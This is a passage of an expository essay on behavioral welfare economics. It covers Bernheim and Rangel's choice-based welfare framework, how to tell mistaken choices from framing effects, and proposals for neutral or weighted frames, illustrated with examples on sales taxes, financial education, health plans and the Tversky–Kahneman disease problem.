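Asking her which of the two choices should stand would add another choice to the domain. She would also have to decide the day before or earlier, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that her decision would then be open to the same doubt as the earlier choice. Letting her choose again, between that decision and the choice it rejected, would start a regress. Counting the dates would not help either. She would choose the 15 on many days before the reward and the 10 only on the day itself, but that may be the day when people usually make such choices.

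### Judgements made when someone asks

In 2008, Bernheim wanted to avoid depending on any theory of what lies behind a choice. By 2016, he had changed some of his views and justified the same relation differently. He now assumes that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, so long as we understand what our options will lead to, and that we choose what we judge to be best for us. But he drops the assumption that a single, stable set of preferences lies behind these judgements.

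He asks the reader to imagine someone who is troubled by a financial setback, pleased about a success at work, worried about a family quarrel, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite. This person need not have any overall feeling of well-being. If they have to make a choice or say how their life is going, they weigh these things against each other on the spot, which psychologists call the construction of preferences. The weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind, so the person may weigh the same considerations differently on another occasion without misunderstanding anything either time. Both choices then deserve deference, even though they conflict.

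Bernheim supports this view mainly by introspection, writing that it has "the greater ring of truth" for him. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, add that what people say they would choose differs systematically from what they do choose. If people could look up a ranking in their heads, they should be able to report it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people might have a ranking and misreport it. But Bernheim's argument requires only that judgements may be constructed. If so, a conflict between two choices does not prove that one of them is mistaken, and an economist who wants to exclude one needs further evidence.

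The idea also raises a problem for anyone who relies on choice. If people construct their judgements, they construct their answers to questions about happiness as well as their choices, and an economist might use the answers instead. Bernheim replies that a choice and a policy recommendation are both meant to select the best option for the person. A survey answer has a different purpose, and it depends on what the words mean to the person answering. He describes a woman at a party who says that wine would make her happier than soda, but takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her choice takes account of the drive, which matters to her but is left out of her answer.

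Someone who accepts all this may still be uneasy about deferring to judgements that change so easily. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which the weather at the moment of choice affects decisions that have no immediate consequences. They know of no objective reason to say that rain biases people and sunshine does not, or the reverse. Some would conclude that neither judgement has much authority, and Robert Sugden rejects choice altogether as a foundation for judging welfare. Bernheim answers that an analyst who weighs the parts of a person's experience differently from that person only disagrees with her, and has no objective reason to replace her judgement with his own.

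### Two steps and a burden of proof

The 2016 article turns this into a procedure in which the economist first identifies the choices that merit deference and then applies P* to them. The domain G and the relation P* are the same as in Bernheim and Rangel's 2009 framework, but there they took G as given until near the end. Bernheim now starts by selecting the domain, using a standard he derives from his assumptions about judgement.

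Bernheim contrasts this with the more common approach of modelling how true preferences produce choices and then working backwards from the choices to the preferences. That approach requires a consistent set of choices, so if two conflict, the economist has to find a reason to discard one, however little she knows about what caused the conflict. Under Bernheim's procedure, she can discard the choices she has evidence against and leave the remaining conflicts unresolved.

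Bernheim's criticism of a 2009 study of sales taxes shows how much evidence he expects. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes tax than when the shop adds it at the till. Their welfare analysis treats the purchases made with tax on the label as the correct ones. Bernheim agrees that this would be reasonable if one set of purchases had to be mistaken. But a label that mentions tax might instead make shoppers think about giving money to the government, and so change how they weigh the purchase. The researchers' survey also found that shoppers know about the tax even when it is not on the label. To justify excluding the purchases made without tax on the label, Bernheim would want evidence that shoppers fail to think of the tax while deciding.

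Economists could exclude few situations if they had to meet this standard for each one before calculating anything. Bernheim and Rangel had already allowed them to classify a situation as provisionally suspect if reasonable people would tend to agree that it makes the relevant information hard to take in. Anyone who disagrees can put the situation back and see whether the conclusion changes. In 2016, Bernheim presented this as a general advantage of the framework, since economists can repeat their analysis under different views of which choices merit deference.

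In the example with the two dates, suppose the later reward is worth 25. It ranks above the 10 in all three domains, so a planner can recommend it without deciding which date to trust. If it is worth 15, it ranks above the 10 when only the earlier choice counts and below it when only the later choice counts, and the two are unranked when both choices count. An economist who recommends the 15 is therefore relying on her reason for excluding the choice made on the day, and others can examine that reason. Provisional exclusion does relax the burden of proof, because she can exclude a choice before proving anything against it, but comparing the domains still shows how much her recommendation depends on the exclusion.

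### How little may be left

P* may rank so few options that a planner cannot use it. Suppose the woman with the two rewards starts planning a week before the sooner one arrives, and the domain includes every sequence of steps by which she might decide. The later reward ranks above the sooner reward of 10 only if it is worth more than 1,280, because each extra day doubles the threshold. It ranks below the sooner reward only if it is worth less than about 0.16.

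The lower figure comes from foreseen temptation, as in the earlier example of the treat, though it seems absurd. Each day, she would give up what she is waiting for to get an immediate treat worth just over half as much. If such treats will be available every day, she foresees ending up with about 0.16 on the second day, so on the first day she would commit to a later reward worth 0.2, even with the 10 on the menu. Few people are this impatient, but all her choices in the example follow from one simple theory of behaviour, and none of them comes from misunderstanding her options.

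Bernheim and Rangel worry that choice might be nearly useless as a guide if the domain included all conceivable situations, and they give two replies. First, situations that confuse or manipulate people can be removed. Second, an economist seldom needs such a broad domain, because she works with a particular theory, say of anchoring or impatience, and includes only the situations it covers. Such theories usually describe behaviour that is coherent in many respects, and P* preserves whatever the choices agree on.

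Restricting the domain to one theory makes P* finer, but it can exclude choices without meeting the burden of proof. An economist who studies only anchors leaves out every conflict due to the order of the options or the time of day, without having shown that anything is wrong with those choices. Her conclusions hold for the frames she studied, but P* might no longer support them if she added the others. Removing situations that confuse or manipulate people is easier to defend, but how much it helps depends on how many conflicts come from confusion. If people construct their judgements, many conflicts may have other causes. Bernheim and Taubinsky report that using objective criteria to "clean" choice data does not generally remove all the significant inconsistencies.

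Bernheim also replies that when P* leaves a question open, it does so because our knowledge is limited. He says an economist who dislikes the ambiguity should return to the first step and look for evidence about the conflicting choices. He reports that the ambiguity can be small even when frames differ greatly, as in his own work on pension defaults. But evidence about what people misunderstand will not always resolve a conflict. If someone understands her options equally well in rain and in sunshine and still chooses differently, an economist could learn everything about how she decides and have no more reason than before to trust one choice over the other.

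## The case for excluding uninformed or unreflective choices

People sometimes choose without understanding their options. An economist who keeps such a choice in the domain lets it cancel an informed choice by the same person. Even Bernheim and Rangel, who place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude a choice, would exclude this one. But it is difficult to show that someone misunderstood their options without first deciding what they should have chosen. It is even harder to justify excluding a choice because they made it without reflection, or would change it if asked to reconsider.

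### What makes a choice a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this easily becomes circular, because economists identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences, and infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Someone convinced that the man at lunch really prefers salad could dismiss his sandwich order as a mistake and cite his salad order as proof. Someone convinced that he really prefers the sandwich could dismiss the salad order in the same way.

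Bernheim starts from a case that nobody disputes. American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right, and some of them are injured or killed. Bernheim would pull back a visitor who stepped in front of a bus, and would expect to be thanked. But it is hard to say what makes the visitor's choice a mistake. Calling it obviously stupid doesn't give other economists a criterion they can apply to other cases. Regret is not enough either, since relying on it favours the later judgement over the earlier one without giving a reason.

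His definition of a mistake has two conditions. First, the person chooses based on an understanding of her options that contradicts information available to her, which he calls characterisation failure. Second, she would choose a different option from the same menu in a setting where she does not misunderstand. The pedestrian acts as if the road were clear when a glance to the right would show him a bus. He meets both conditions if he waits for traffic in similar streets when he looks both ways.

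The second condition is needed because people can make the right decision for the wrong reason. Bernheim imagines that Norma looks inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, later misremembers the pears as bananas, and picks the yellow box. This is characterisation failure, but it is a mistake only if she would pick the red box after looking again. She might not, because she might also prefer pears to apples.

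This definition does not refer to what Norma truly prefers. An economist can compare her belief about the box with what is in it, and then compare her choice with the one she makes when she knows. Some of what Norma says afterwards can also help. The economist learns of a false belief if she says "I thought there were bananas in this box", but "I wish I had picked the apples" may only mean that she has changed her mind.

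An economist can exclude a choice without knowing exactly what the person believed. In another of Bernheim's examples, a student will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. Nobody knows her real chance of passing, so her underconfidence can't be established directly. But suppose she recalls passing 70 per cent of her past science tests, when she actually passed 90 per cent, and would pay $80 once someone reminds her. If further questions turn up no other false belief, only the $80 valuation belongs in the domain. If she had refused to buy at $70, her faulty memory would have cost her $10.

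An economist can exclude a choice because of characterisation failure alone. Suppose a person misunderstands a menu in one frame and understands it in another. If she chooses the same option both times, dropping the misinformed choice leaves P* unchanged, because the informed choice already removes the same comparisons. If she chooses differently, the misinformed choice was a mistake and the economist has grounds to drop it. To claim that the misunderstanding harmed her, the economist must also show that she chooses differently when she understands the menu.

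The word "available" also limits the definition. Bernheim and Rangel describe a menu as the options a person has according to the information available to her, so a sensible gamble that loses is not a mistake. Nor is buying a food that will make her ill, if her beliefs did not contradict anything she could have known. Few economists would take that purchase as a guide to her welfare. Elsewhere Bernheim says that only "correctly informed" judgements deserve deference, a broader principle that might exclude the purchase.

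For some people, hardly any informed choices remain. Bernheim and Rangel give dementia, severe brain injuries and early childhood as examples. They suggest replacing the missing choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is sound, and accept that this is paternalistic.

### Ten dollars at 6 per cent a day

Outside such cases, economists have to look for misunderstandings one at a time. Bernheim shows how with an example about compound interest. A man called Norman can buy an asset that invests $10 for 15 days at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily. Or he can buy one that simply promises $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same apart from a few cents, since

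10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97.

The description is therefore part of the frame. Let p* be the most he would pay for the asset when it is described by its interest rate, and q* the most he would pay when it is described as a promise of $24. If p* and q* differ, his choices depend on the frame.

Suppose he would pay 80 cents now for each dollar he expects in 15 days. He then values the promise of $24 at $19.20. But if he doesn't understand compounding, he may add 60 cents a day to the original $10, expect $19, and value the other asset at only $15.20. At a price of $16 he would turn it down and lose $3.20 by his own informed valuation. His loss can approach but not exceed $4, the gap between p* and q*.

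If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20, his average loss is

(q* − p*)² / 20,

or 80 cents. Halving the gap to $2 would cut the average loss to 20 cents, because a smaller gap makes a wrong decision both rarer and less costly.

The gap alone does not prove Norman made a mistake. He might have understood both descriptions but thought about different aspects of the future when he read each one. Bernheim would therefore test him on compound interest. If he fails, an economist has grounds to exclude his choices about the asset described by its interest rate and keep his choices about the $24. The test does not show that all his choices about the $24 are sound, and he may still value it differently in the morning and the evening.

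Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used this method to test whether financial education improves decisions. They asked participants to value pairs of equivalent assets, one described simply and the other in terms of compound interest. They then compared groups that received different kinds of teaching with a control group. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) cites an early version of the study, which found that valuations differed by 10 to 15 per cent between the two descriptions when people had received no further teaching.

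The main course did not increase welfare overall, even though participants understood compound interest much better afterwards and said they used what they had learned. They also placed higher values on the assets described in terms of compound interest, which people are widely thought to undervalue. But only the course's motivational rhetoric changed their valuations, and it did so indiscriminately, while the substance of the teaching improved their knowledge.

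Suppose Ann undervalues an asset by $4 and Ben values it correctly. A rousing lecture persuades both of them to offer $4 more. Ann now values the asset correctly, but Ben overvalues it by $4, so their combined loss is unchanged. An economist who looked only at the direction of the average change would have called the lecture a success. One who took the choices people make after a course as the standard would have assumed it was a success. Ambuehl and his colleagues avoided both mistakes by comparing participants' valuations with those they gave for the simply described assets.

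### Tax labels and light bulbs

Chetty, Looney and Kroft took less care over this step in their study of sales taxes. For three weeks, they added tax-inclusive prices to the labels of about 750 products in a grocery store, and sales of those products fell by about 8 per cent. Put in terms of his definition, Bernheim's objection is that they assumed, without showing, that purchases made without the full price on display involved characterisation failure.

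A shopper buys a lotion when the label shows the pre-tax price of $10, but not when it shows $10.70 with tax. If she forgot about the tax when she bought it, the purchase was a mistake. But if she knew the full price both times and minded the tax only when the label drew her attention to it, P* does not rank having the lotion against keeping the money.

The researchers' survey is evidence that shoppers are not simply ignorant of the tax, but it does not rule out inattention, since people can know a tax rate when asked and still not think of it while shopping. It would be better to ask shoppers at the shelf what they expect to pay. If the woman says $10 and puts the lotion back when she hears the right figure, her choice meets both conditions for a mistake. Bernheim is therefore right that the researchers did not prove their interpretation, although it may still be correct.

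Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky studied how information affects people's choice of light bulbs. Participants chose between incandescent and energy-efficient bulbs at various prices, and some learned how much each kind would cost to run before choosing again. Allcott and Taubinsky used the informed choices to measure how much people had undervalued the efficient bulbs. They concluded that a moderate subsidy might raise welfare, but that poor information and inattention did not by themselves justify banning incandescent bulbs.

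This design is closer to what Bernheim asks for, because the same people choose with and without the relevant facts. It still depends on the information changing what participants knew, not just what they were thinking about. Telling people about running costs could draw their attention to those costs more than to the colour of the light, much as a motivational lecture can make saving seem more attractive. Asking participants about running costs before and after the lesson would help separate the two effects.

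### Ranking frames by how well they inform

Occasionally one option is better than another on any reasonable view, so economists can recognise a mistake without asking people what they believe. Caplin and Martin describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with lotteries in which the colour of a marble determines the prize.

| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
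| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

Lottery B is at least as good as lottery A whichever colour of marble is drawn, and better for two of the colours. All 88 people who chose between A and B took B. Lottery C gives the same chances of the same prizes as A, and D gives the same as B, but a green marble wins money in C and loses money in D. Of the 124 people who chose between C and D, 58 per cent took C, the worse lottery. Few economists would hesitate to exclude those choices.

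Health insurance offers a similar case. Some companies have offered their employees plans that cost more than another plan whatever happens to the employee's health. In an experiment by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, 48 per cent of participants chose such a plan when they read the descriptions given to employees, but only 18 per cent did when the deductibles were explained in plain language.

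Most choices involve a trade-off, so an economist cannot compare frames by counting wrong answers. Caplin and Martin have developed a test for these cases. It assumes that a frame changes only what people know about their options, and that they choose as well as they can given what they know. It does not assume what they want. One frame ranks above another if it leads to better decisions under every set of preferences that could explain the observed choices.

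A hypothetical choice between a cheap "Value" health plan and a more expensive "Premium" one illustrates this. Half the time both plans give access to the same doctors, and otherwise the Premium plan gives access to better ones. The table shows how often people choose the Value plan.

| Framing | Same doctors | Premium plan has better doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language about deductibles | 90% | 70% |

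Normal framing can be better overall than plain language, even though plain language seems to help because more people choose the cheaper Value plan. Let s be how much better the Value plan is when both plans have the same doctors, and d how much better the Premium plan is when its doctors are better. Compared with plain language, normal framing leads to 10 percentage points fewer good decisions when the doctors are the same and 50 percentage points more when the Premium plan's doctors are better. Normal framing is therefore better overall if d is more than a fifth of s.

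The choices show that normal framing is better under any preferences that fit the data. Under plain language, people choose the Premium plan 10 per cent of the time when the doctors are the same and 30 per cent of the time when its doctors are better. Someone who chooses it is three times as likely to be getting better doctors as not, so choosing it makes sense only if d is at least a third of s.

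Comparing how much information each pattern of choices carries leads to the same conclusion. Randomly switching about 63 per cent of the Premium choices under normal framing to Value, and 3 per cent of the Value choices to Premium, produces exactly the pattern under plain language. Random switching cannot add information, so people must be at least as well informed under normal framing as under plain language.

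Caplin and Martin calculate that, in this example, their test can rank the two frames in two-thirds of the possible data sets that some set of preferences could explain. The ranking depends on the assumption that framing changes only what people know. If plain language about deductibles makes people care more about money while they are choosing, they may understand the information about doctors perfectly well but give the doctors a different weight. Bernheim's objection to the tax study would then apply here too. The test also ranks only whole frames, and people may still make mistakes under the better frame that an economist would want to exclude.

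### Nudged choices as the benchmark

Economists who evaluate many policies at once rarely have evidence about what each person understood. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) use 1,289 estimates from 610 studies to compare nudges with taxes and subsidies for cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccines, electricity and water. In their main calculations, they assume that a nudge removes all of the bias it targets and causes no discomfort. They therefore treat the choices people make after a nudge as the benchmark, and any earlier choices that differ as mistakes.

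The assumption has a large effect on how mistaken people appear to be. Let T be the percentage change in consumption that a nudge causes, ε the percentage change that a 1 per cent change in price causes, p the price, and θ the share of the bias that the nudge removes. The average bias in dollars, giving more weight to people who respond more to price, is

(T / ε) × p / θ.

For cigarettes, the average nudge reduces demand as much as a 28 per cent tax would, or about $2.25 a pack in the United States. If the nudge corrects all of smokers' bias (θ = 1), they overvalue a pack by $2.25, but if it corrects only 17 per cent of the bias (θ = 0.17), they overvalue it by about $13. As List and colleagues acknowledge, field data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because fully correcting a small bias can have the same effect on consumption as correcting a small part of a large one.

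List and colleagues repeat their calculations with values of θ based on an experiment by Allcott, Taubinsky and two co-authors that measured the quality of people's choices separately. These are about 0.44 for electricity and water and 0.17 for cigarettes, alcohol and vaccines. In four of the five markets, taxes or subsidies still produce a larger total gain than nudges. For cigarettes, the nudge does better in the main calculations, but the tax does better with the lower value of θ. List and colleagues can therefore rank most of these policies without knowing exactly which choices to trust, although the estimated gains depend on which choices they trust.

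These calculations still assume that a nudge removes the same share of everyone's bias. The financial-education study found that rhetoric changed people's valuations whether or not they had been making a mistake. If cigarette or electricity nudges work the same way, they will lead some people who had been choosing well to choose badly, and changing θ will not reveal this.

A nudge can also improve people's choices without leading them to the right ones. Bernheim imagines a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on a cruise would lead him to save 10 per cent of his income. After a careful explanation from a neutral adviser, he would save 8 per cent, but he would choose 10 per cent over nothing if those were the only options. If good advice is too expensive to provide for everyone, the advertisements are therefore an improvement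 by his own informed judgement. But an economist who took 10 per cent as the benchmark would wrongly conclude that 8 per cent was too little.

### Letting people revise their choices

If nobody can identify a false belief, economists might show a person her conflicting choices and ask her to think again. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did something like this in an experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. Those whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit them.

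Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students hypothetical questions about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised answers fit almost all of the axioms better, with an exception related to regret.

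People tend to become more consistent when they reconsider their choices, though not completely consistent. This is evidence against the view that every conflict reflects two equally considered judgements. Someone who sees a conflict between her choices and immediately wants to fix it does not seem to stand by both.

For welfare analysis, it matters how a person resolves a conflict between her choices, as well as whether she does. Suppose a hundred people order salad at one o'clock and a sandwich at four, and all want to be consistent once they notice. If half settle on salad and half on the sandwich, everyone has removed the conflict, but an economist has learned nothing general about which hour's choices to trust. If ninety settle on salad, the one o'clock choices look more trustworthy, unless people happened to be reconsidering just after lunch. An experimenter could check by asking some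 of them to reconsider at one and others at four. If both groups chose salad in the same proportion, this would be better evidence than consistency alone. If the hour still made a difference, the reconsidered choices would have the same problem as the original ones.

### Choices between choices

Revision also faces the regress that Bernheim and Rangel describe. When a person chooses between two of her earlier choices, she makes that choice in a frame too, so its authority is as open to question as that of the earlier two. Asking her to confirm it only adds another framed choice. Her answers might also conflict at every level of the regress, or form a cycle. With three frames, f, g and h, she might prefer her choice in f to her choice in g, her choice in g to her choice in h, and her choice in h to her choice in f.

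This regress undermines revision as a source of authority, but a revision can still be useful as evidence. Suppose Norma looks at her two choices and says, "I forgot that there were pears in the yellow box." An economist can exclude the choice Norma made while she had forgotten, because her belief about what was in the box was false, whether or not she confirms the revision.

If Norma says only that she has thought about it more and now prefers apples, that doesn't show the economist that her earlier choice was mistaken. Reflection can help people notice what they missed, so long deliberation may be a sign that someone is well informed. But Bernheim and Rangel also take seriously the possibility that people overthink rewards when they consider them from a distance. Treating the reflective choice as correct by definition rules out this possibility without evidence.

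A defender of reflection could reply that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that most of us give more weight to our considered judgements than to our impulses. Bernheim and Rangel call any such stopping point arbitrary, which is fair if only choices may justify it, as their framework requires. Someone who values self-government might have a good philosophical reason to stop at reflection, but would be relying on that value rather than on evidence from choices.

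### Trusting simple choices

Economists can also avoid asking people about their choices by trusting those made in simple decisions. Bernheim and Rangel call this a simplicity criterion, and suggest it would favour a single choice between two options. If people favour the names at the top only on longer lists, Bernheim would let an economist keep the choices from pairs and drop the rest, without needing to know how the longer lists influenced people.

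A domain containing only pairs risks producing cycles, as in the earlier example with a, b and c. The person's choice from all three options would break the cycle, but the simplicity criterion excludes it.

If the person has made a single choice from every pair of options, an economist can check for this problem by looking for cycles among groups of three, because any longer cycle implies one of these. With ten options, this means observing 45 pairs and checking 120 groups of three. If none of the groups forms a cycle, the choices give a complete ranking. This check can fail when the person has chosen from the pairs in several frames. P* might then rank a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a, without ranking a against c or b against d. No group of three would form a cycle, so the check would miss the cycle of four.

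Some theories of behaviour rule out cycles among choices made from pairs at the same date. In the quasi-hyperbolic model of impatience, for example, those choices are enough to recover everything a person is trying to maximise at that date. But Bernheim and Rangel note that her choices at different dates can still conflict, however simple they are.

Simple decisions can also be misleading. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, each choice was between only two lotteries. Everyone chose the better lottery from A and B, but most people chose the worse one from C and D, even though C and D had fewer outcomes to compare.

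## The case for a neutral frame, or for weighting frames

An economist who can't find a false belief behind a choice might assess the frame instead. Some frames obviously push people towards one option, as a pre-ticked box does. If a frame favoured no option, a choice made in it would seem to come from the person rather than the presentation. The economist could keep the choices made in this neutral frame and discard any from other frames that conflict with them.

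### Required choice

The simplest way to stop a default from influencing people is to remove it and make them choose. The shopper who gives the default a bonus of 1.5 would then always take the most valuable option on the menu. If only the frame without a default counts, P* ranks all three of her options instead of one pair.

Cass Sunstein thinks regulators should presume that people are the best judges of what is good for them, as long as they are well informed and fairly free of biases. To apply this, he suggests finding out what informed people choose, and what people choose when they decide actively instead of ending up with an option through inertia. The presumption can be overturned, for instance if people's choices make their lives go badly by their own standards.

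The way the economist finds the active choosers can bias the estimate of what the whole group wants. Suppose 100 employees save nothing unless they fill in a form. Forty would like to save $300 a month and sixty would like to save $50, but the form puts off anyone with little to gain. If only the forty fill it in, the active choosers all want to save $300, although the average for the whole group is $150. Making all 100 answer removes this bias, which is an advantage of required choice.

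But required choice also changes how much effort people make and what they pay attention to. Someone who would have kept the default without reading the form now has to read it and think about options she might never have considered. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe such a person as acting as if leaving the default had a cost, γ. She chooses the option x that maximises

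u(x) − γ (with γ subtracted only if x is not the default).

The shopper's bonus works the same way, since she acts as if leaving the default cost her 1.5. Her welfare has the same form, except that πγ replaces γ, where γ is the apparent cost and π is the share of it that really makes her worse off.

Several explanations of why people keep defaults fit this model, and they imply different values of π. If choosing takes a person mental effort and she judges the effort correctly, π is 1. If she overestimates it, π is between 0 and 1. If she didn't notice the other options, π is 0. She may also be impatient, counting today's trouble in full and later benefits at half. A form that is $50 worth of trouble then puts her off any benefit below $100, so π is 0.5.

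Her choices can reveal γ, but not π. Goldin and Reck cite two studies in which apparent switching costs fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers allowed for inattention. This suggests that attention matters a great deal, but it does not determine π, because paying attention may itself be a real cost.

Requiring someone to choose could provide good evidence about which option suits her and still be a bad policy, because it imposes the effort of choosing on her. It could also provide poor evidence if she is in a hurry and takes whatever is at the top of the form.

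### Lives saved and lives lost

Removing the default doesn't settle how to describe the options. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem is the best-known example of how much the description can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

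| Wording | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Different people answered each version. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of them would have answered differently under the other wording, because at most 22 per cent would choose the certain programme both times and at most 28 per cent would choose the gamble both times. (The lives at stake belong to other people, so the answers are not directly about the choosers' own welfare. A patient choosing between treatments could face the same two wordings.)

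An obvious remedy is to say both that 200 people will live and that 400 will die. One argument for this wording is that it leaves less room for misunderstanding. "200 people will be saved" does not strictly rule out that more will be, and a reader who took it to mean "at least 200" had a good reason to choose that programme. For this reader, an economist should prefer the balanced wording because it corrects a false belief, but an unbalanced wording that corrected the belief would have the same advantage.

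Other readers will have worked out that if 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die. They understood the options under either wording but weighed them differently depending on the wording. For them, the balanced wording is a third frame with features of its own, such as whether the survivors or the deaths come first. It doesn't establish whether the proper starting point is that everyone will die or that everyone will live.

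Suppose half of the people who read the balanced wording chose the certain programme. That figure lies between the 22 and 72 per cent for the other two wordings, but it would be the right measure of what people want only if those wordings distorted choices by about the same amount in opposite directions. The three percentages cannot establish that. A third frame also cannot restore a ranking under P* for someone whose choice changed between the first two. The balanced wording alone would determine the ranking only if the economist excluded the other two.

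### Random order

When the order of a list affects what people choose, an economist can shuffle the list. Suppose 40 out of 100 people choose x regardless of the order, 20 choose y regardless of the order, and the other 40 choose the first option they see. If each order is equally likely, about 60 people will choose x and 40 will choose y.

With two options, this method splits the people whose choice depends on the order evenly between x and y, whether they favour the first option or the last. x's lead of 20 is therefore exactly its lead among those who choose consistently. This gives a city that wants a ballot to be fair to the candidates a good reason to randomise their order.

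Shuffling the list is less useful for judging anyone's welfare, because each voter still sees only one order. If a woman chose x because it came first, knowing that a coin toss put it there doesn't make her choice a better guide to what is good for her. The economist might assume that the 40 people who follow the order have the same preferences as the 60 who don't, but shuffling doesn't support that assumption.

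What counts as neutral also depends on how the economist divides up the options. Suppose a menu lists one salad and three almost identical sandwiches in random order. A customer who always takes the first item gets a sandwich three times out of four. Random ordering favours no single item, but it favours sandwiches over salad. The economist has to decide whether the frame should be neutral between items or between kinds of food.

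Thaler and Sunstein argue that designers cannot avoid deciding how to present options. A cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere, and where she puts it affects what people take. Shuffling the dishes every morning is also a design. So is a form with no default, because somebody must decide what happens to a person who leaves it blank. Thaler and Sunstein are right that nobody can choose without a frame, but a frame could still favour none of the options, and some frames could be better guides to welfare than others.

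### Neutral but misleading

Even a symmetric frame can mislead people. Suppose a bank offers a $10,000 loan with either 12 monthly payments of $870 or 48 of $250. An advertisement that gives only the monthly payments treats the two loans alike, but someone who takes a low payment to mean a cheap loan will choose the longer one, which costs $12,000 in total instead of $10,440. Giving only the totals would also treat the loans alike, but it would hide how much the borrower must pay each month.

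Tversky and Kahneman's lotteries C and D are a real example. Most people chose the worse one, even though both were described in the same format.

An asymmetric frame can be accurate. If one of two bottles contains bleach and the other water, a warning on the bleach favours the water. Removing the warning would make the bottles look alike, and people's choices would then be a much worse guide to their welfare.

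Neutrality is therefore different from accuracy, and accuracy is what gives an economist a reason to trust a choice. Sunstein's proposal asks for both, since he wants choosers to be informed as well as active. Most of the support for his proposal comes from the requirement that choosers be informed, which is also the reason to exclude uninformed choices. When someone is equally well informed in two frames, neutrality might still favour one of them, but only for an economist who already believes that the other frame distorts the chooser's judgement. If defaults, for example, help people by sparing them a tiresome decision, a frame without a default has no special authority.

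### Following the more common choice

If no frame deserves complete trust, an economist might give each some weight. The simplest method is to follow the choice a person makes most often. Bernheim and Rangel call this the preponderance criterion, and they raise two objections to it.

One problem with weighting frames by counting them is that frames can be multiplied at will. Suppose someone chooses the certain programme when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths, so that each option is chosen in one frame. If an experimenter prints the second version in ten typefaces, the gamble is chosen in ten frames and the certain programme in one. An economist would want to count the ten typefaces as a single frame, but then she needs a rule for when two frames are the same, and she cannot get that rule from the choices. She could instead weight each frame by how often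 the person meets it in ordinary life, but then an advertiser could change the conclusion about what is good for that person by buying more advertisements.

Their other objection is that a rare frame may be the best one, because a person might misunderstand her options unless someone presents them in a particular way, which might seldom happen. Bernheim and Rangel describe a man who chooses x when he hears the alternatives described, and y when part of the description is in writing and the room is dark. Choosing y many times in the dark would not strengthen the case for y.

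Counting frames has some merit under special conditions. Suppose that each of three frames leads a person to the better option 70 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 78 per cent of the time. But this requires each frame to be right more often than not and the frames not to share a distortion, and an economist who knew that would already know a good deal about which frames to trust.

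### One correct frame, but which one?

Canishk Naik, of the London School of Economics, and Daniel Reck, Goldin's co-author, propose a more careful way to weight frames in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024). They assume that the person has a true ranking of her options, that her choices within each frame are consistent, and that one of the frames reveals the true ranking, though the planner doesn't know which. This last assumption is the stronger of the two about candidate rankings described earlier. It justifies respecting P*, because an option that is better in every frame must be better in the correct one.

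They then treat the frames much as economists treat different people. If a policy helps some people and harms others, a planner has to decide how much each gain and loss matters. If an option is better in one frame and worse in another, the planner has to make the same kind of decision about a single person. Suppose two frames, f and g, imply these values for three options:

| Option | Value if f is correct | Value if g is correct | Average with weight 0.7 on f | Worst case |
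|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 20 | 76 | 20 |
| y | 20 | 100 | 44 | 20 |
| z | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

P* ranks none of these pairs. A planner who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that f is correct can take the weighted average, and should then choose x. She should choose z if the probability is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, and y if it is lower. This method always produces a complete ranking, and it can favour a compromise such as z, which the person would never choose from this menu in either frame but which is fairly good in both.

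A cautious planner might also dislike large disagreements between frames. If she averages the square roots of the values, z scores slightly higher than x even when f has a weight of 0.7.

Some planners won't have a single probability in mind. Naik and Reck let such a planner consider a range of weights and judge each option by its lowest average within that range. If she thinks the weight on f is between 0.65 and 0.75, the lowest average for x is 72, and she chooses x. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8, the lowest average for x is 68, and she chooses z. If she can't rule out any weight, she compares the worst cases in the last column.

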